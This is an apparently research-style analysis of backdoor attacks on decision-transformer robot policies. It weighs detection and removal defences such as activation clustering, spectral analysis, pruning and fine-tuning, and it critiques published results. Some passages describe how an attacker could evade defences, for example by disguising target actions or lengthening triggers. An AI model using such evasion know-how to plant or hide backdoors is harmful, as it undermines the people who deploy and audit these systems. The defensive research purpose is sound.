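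The results for adversarial actions are the most relevant to backdoors, because the altered labels are consistent. They show that a decision transformer will learn systematically wrong actions from its data, and that value estimates may help RIQL reject some of them. An attacker could remove that protection by adding false rewards that make the wrong actions look valuable. The results for corrupted rewards are also partly relevant, since they suggest that changing rewards alone is a weak way to attack a decision transformer.

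The implications of the results for corrupted states are less clear. If the model relies on the rest of the window when one state is wrong, it may also pay less attention to a trigger that appears in only one state. That would fit the low success of some dataset-poisoning attacks with single-step triggers. An attacker could get around this by showing the trigger for longer. The corruption experiments also don't test a fixed pattern that predicts the action.

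Imitation may explain both the resistance to noise and the exposure to backdoors. When Yang and colleagues replaced IQL's imitation step with one that followed the value estimates directly, IQL's score under corruption fell almost to zero. They concluded that imitation was the main source of its robustness. A learner that stays close to the recorded actions is less likely to be misled by bad value estimates, but it will also copy an action that an attacker has paired with a trigger. Many value-based learners also imitate to some extent, so imitation doesn't clearly separate the two families.

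Robust Decision Transformer might stop some backdoors, although it was designed for errors that are far from the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for each of Hopper's three action components and the poisoned label is 1 for each. The squared error is 1.92, so with β at 1, the setting for Hopper, the label gets a weight of 0.15. If the model learns the trigger and its error falls to 0.1 per component, the weight rises to 0.97 and the correction step probably won't change the label. The defence therefore has to suppress the poisoned examples before the model learns to predict them.

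An attacker could make that harder by choosing a target action close to ordinary ones, or by repeating the target action throughout a trajectory so that the model can predict it by copying the previous action. No one seems to have published a test of this defence against a backdoor.

Removing suspicious steps from the dataset could also cause problems for a decision transformer. Liu and colleagues found that sequence models did not work properly on trajectories with the corrupted steps deleted. A defender who finds a trigger may therefore need to repair the affected steps or discard the whole trajectory.

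## How visible the backdoor is inside the model

A defender with no suspicious dataset to search can look inside the trained model instead. Each layer of a network computes numbers called activations from its input, and a trigger that changes the action must change some of them. Dai and colleagues tried five methods of detecting or removing TrojanTO's backdoor, and one of them, activation clustering, found nothing. They attribute this to the decision transformer's mixture of token types, which would make backdoors unusually hard to find in sequence models, but their other results fit that explanation poorly.

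All five tests used the ordinary decision transformer, a single random seed and the all-ones target, which is among the easiest to plant.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed activation clustering to find poisoned examples in a training set. Dai and colleagues followed the version in *BAFFLE*. The defender runs a mixture of clean and triggered inputs through the model and records the activations in the second-to-last layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each input's activations to three numbers by keeping the directions in which the activations vary most. A clustering algorithm then divides the inputs into two groups. If one group holds less than 35% of the inputs, the defender labels everything in it as triggered.

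Against TrojanTO, precision (the share of flagged inputs that contained the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered inputs that the method flagged) were both 0%. Triggered and clean activations could still differ. If the algorithm splits the inputs 55 to 45, perhaps by which leg is on the ground, neither group is small enough to flag and both scores are zero.

The same result occurs without a sequence model. In *BAFFLE*, precision and recall were both zero in seven of the 27 combinations of learner and robot task, although those learners have no token types. CQL on HalfCheetah was one of the seven, but the method found 70% of CQL's triggered inputs on Walker2d with 99% precision, and all of them on the driving task with no false positives. Because the results vary this much, a zero for one seed of a decision transformer is weak evidence about the architecture.

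The method also works poorly against post-training attacks such as TrojanTO. The victim has no poisoned training set to inspect, so the triggered inputs have to come from deployment. One triggered step in a 1,000-step run would be 0.1% of the data, which is probably too little to form one of two clusters.

### The token-type explanation

Dai and colleagues argue that activations differ much more between states, actions and returns-to-go than between clean and triggered states, and that the larger differences hide the smaller one.

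A one-dimensional example shows how this could happen. Suppose return tokens have activations around −10, state tokens around 0 and action tokens around 4, with a natural variance of 1 within each type. The trigger adds 2 to a tenth of the state tokens. Across all tokens, the differences between types contribute about 35 to the variance and the trigger contributes 0.12. Among state tokens alone, the trigger accounts for 0.36 of a total variance of 1.36, or about a quarter.

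A clustering algorithm would put the return tokens in one group and everything else in the other. Return tokens make up a third of all tokens, just under the 35% limit, so the defender would flag all of them and none of the triggered states, giving zero precision and zero recall.

This works only if the defender treats every token as a separate data point, which would be odd because a decision transformer's action comes from the output at the newest state token. A defender would naturally take the activations there, and those all belong to one token type. Another reason to look there is that the newest state is the last of the 59 tokens in a full window, so the causal mask prevents a trigger in it from affecting the activations of the other 58.

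Dai and colleagues describe the tokens as "embedded and concatenated". If they joined each window's tokens into one long vector, their explanation has a different problem. Every vector would have the same token types in the same positions, so PCA would remove the constant differences between types when it subtracted the average. Variation in the returns and actions themselves could still obscure the trigger, which would be a different explanation from theirs.

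Their evidence is a t-SNE plot, which arranges activations on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. It compares a clean model with a backdoored one, both running on trajectories without the trigger, and the two sets of points overlap almost completely. This shows only that the backdoor barely changes the model's processing while it is dormant, as expected of a model that still performs well. To explain why clustering failed, the plot would need to compare clean and triggered inputs to the same model.

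A working backdoor must also leave some trace in the activations at the newest state. The last layer typically computes each action component from a weighted sum of those activations, so the trigger has to raise that sum substantially to turn an ordinary action into one near 1, however much the other tokens vary. Ordinary vigorous movements may produce similar sums, which could make the trigger hard to detect, but this would be true of any policy network.

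### What spectral analysis found

Spectral analysis also uses activations. It learns their normal pattern from clean data and flags inputs whose activations deviate from that pattern by more than a threshold. The table shows the share of triggered inputs it flags, followed by the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake.

| Threshold | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% / 8% | 100% / 37% | 1% / 32% |
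| 1.5 | 0% / 5% | 100% / 15% | 0% / 12% |
| 2.0 | 0% / 4% | 100% / 3% | 0% / 4% |
| 2.5 | 0% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |
| 3.0 | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

On HalfCheetah, a threshold of 2.0 caught every triggered input. The model had the same three token types as the others, so differences between token types don't always hide the trigger. The detector would still be hard to use, since a 3% error rate means about 30 false alarms in a 1,000-step run. The defender would also have to find the right threshold without knowing the trigger, and at 2.5 the method caught nothing.

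The failures on the other two robots are more surprising. On Walker2d at the lowest threshold, the method flagged 32% of clean inputs but only 1% of triggered ones. If larger variation had only masked the trigger, these rates should have been about equal. The trigger seems to have made the activations more typical than usual. Perhaps it puts the model in nearly the same internal state each time. If so, a defender might do better to look for inputs whose activations are unusually similar. The result comes from one seed, so it could also be due to when in the run the triggers happened to appear.

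### Detection in other transformer policies

Researchers have had more success with vision-language-action models, transformer policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Like decision transformers, these models mix different kinds of token, but they don't take a requested return.

*TMT* (2026) includes the comparison missing from the TrojanTO tests, a t-SNE plot of clean and triggered inputs to the same backdoored model. The triggered inputs are shifted but still overlap with the clean ones. The paper's detector therefore combines two scores, both learned from clean runs. One measures how unusual the input tokens are. The other averages only the largest errors of a network that predicts how each token's activations will change between two neighbouring layers. Using only the largest errors could also matter for decision transformers, because averaging over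 all 59 tokens in the window would shrink the error at a single triggered state to a 59th of its size.

The researchers tested the detector against three attacks, on tasks it had not seen in training. It caught 100%, 83% and 74% of triggered runs and raised false alarms in 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of clean ones. These figures assume that the detector has already flagged and confirmed a triggered run, because it selects which layers to watch after doing so.

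Older detection methods did badly on unseen tasks, but much of the difficulty came from the tasks being new. DeDe, which flags inputs that a decoder reconstructs poorly, caught 0.6%, 2% and 0% of triggered runs on unseen tasks. When it could learn from clean runs of every task, it caught 83%, 67% and 37%, with false alarms in about 4% to 5% of clean runs. Someone who operates a decision transformer on a single robot task has the easier case, because the detector can learn from clean runs of that task.

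*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracks the model's uncertainty for each token and layer to detect visual triggers. In *TMT*'s comparison on unseen tasks, TrustVLA detected every run in which a white patch made the robot fail. It detected only 18% of runs in which a physical object redirected the robot to another goal, and 0.4% of runs in which a red dot and a trigger word together made the robot open its gripper.

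Neither detector sorts activations by token type, and there seems to be no published experiment that does so for a backdoored return-conditioned model. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, suggest one way to begin. Knowing the trigger, they found a single direction in an image model's activations that represents it, and showed by intervening on that direction that it plays a causal role in the backdoor. For a decision transformer, a simple estimate of the direction would be

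d = average of [h(window with trigger) − h(same window without trigger)]

where h is the activation at the newest state token. The two windows are otherwise identical, so the subtraction cancels differences between token types and between phases of the robot's stride. If new triggered inputs stand apart from clean ones along d, the trigger is visible to someone who knows what to look for.

Researchers could then run activation clustering twice on the same inputs, once with all tokens pooled and once with only the newest state. If clustering failed on the pooled tokens but worked on the newest state, Dai and colleagues would be right about the cause, but a defender could avoid the problem by clustering only the newest state. If it failed both times, token types would not be the main obstacle. Running the same test on a behaviour-cloning policy of similar size, backdoored in the same way, would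 show whether the difficulty is related to sequence modelling.

### Removing the backdoor

A defender may be able to remove the backdoor without finding it. Dai and colleagues tried two versions of pruning, which deletes part of the network. One deletes the neurons with the smallest weights, and the other deletes those whose activations change most when the trigger appears, which requires knowing the trigger. The table averages the results over Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Before pruning, the attack success rate was 100% in every case.

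| Neurons removed | ASR, trigger-sensitive neurons | BTP before and after | ASR, smallest weights | BTP before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.920 | 0.847, 0.674 | 1.000 | 0.836, 0.663 |
| 2% | 0.667 | 0.882, 0.760 | 1.000 | 0.865, 0.804 |
| 5% | 0.573 | 0.628, 0.407 | 1.000 | 0.782, 0.503 |
| 20% | 0.333 | 0.723, 0.379 | 1.000 | 0.802, 0.290 |

Neither version gives a usable model with the backdoor removed. But deleting trigger-sensitive neurons weakened the backdoor while deleting small weights didn't, so the trigger measurably affects the neurons that carry the backdoor. The averages may also hide large differences between robots. A success rate of 0.667 would result if the backdoor survived intact on two robots and vanished on the third. Small differences in BTP mean little here because the score already ranged from 0.628 to 0.882 before pruning.

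The all-ones target may again make the backdoor look more resistant to pruning than it is, because a damaged network can overshoot that target and still carry out the attack, while walking requires precise values. Pruning might disrupt a backdoor much sooner if its target were inside the action range.

Another defence finds the main directions of variation in a set of clean states, then removes everything else from each state before it reaches the model, in the hope that this removes the trigger. With five or eight directions, the attack success rate fell to zero, but BTP never exceeded 0.083. With ten, BTP reached at most 0.161, and the attack still succeeded in 9% to 33% of tests. States on HalfCheetah and Walker2d have 17 numbers, so even ten directions leave out seven, and a direction with little variation may still be essential to a robot's balance. Any policy that needed the discarded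 details would lose performance too, whether or not it had a context window.

Fine-tuning was the most effective defense. On HalfCheetah, Dai and colleagues trained the backdoored model on ten clean trajectories for 10,000 steps, a tenth of the original training steps. The attack success rate fell to 4%, and BTP was 0.917. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have more data than the attacker used.

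The backdoor partly remained, because the triggered action was still close to the target. Measuring the return with the trigger present would show how much harm remains. HalfCheetah is also a favourable case for the defender. Hopper models often lost performance when the attacker retrained them on ten random trajectories, and a defender's retraining could have the same effect.

Fine-tuning, also for a tenth of the original training, did little against the backdoors in *BAFFLE*. But the two experiments used different attacks and different measures of success, so the comparison doesn't show that decision transformers are easier to clean. TrojanTO adds its backdoor in a brief retraining at the end, while the agents in *BAFFLE* learned theirs throughout training, which may embed it more deeply. Fine-tuning a decision transformer that had learned its backdoor from a poisoned dataset would separate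 the effect of the architecture from that of the attack.
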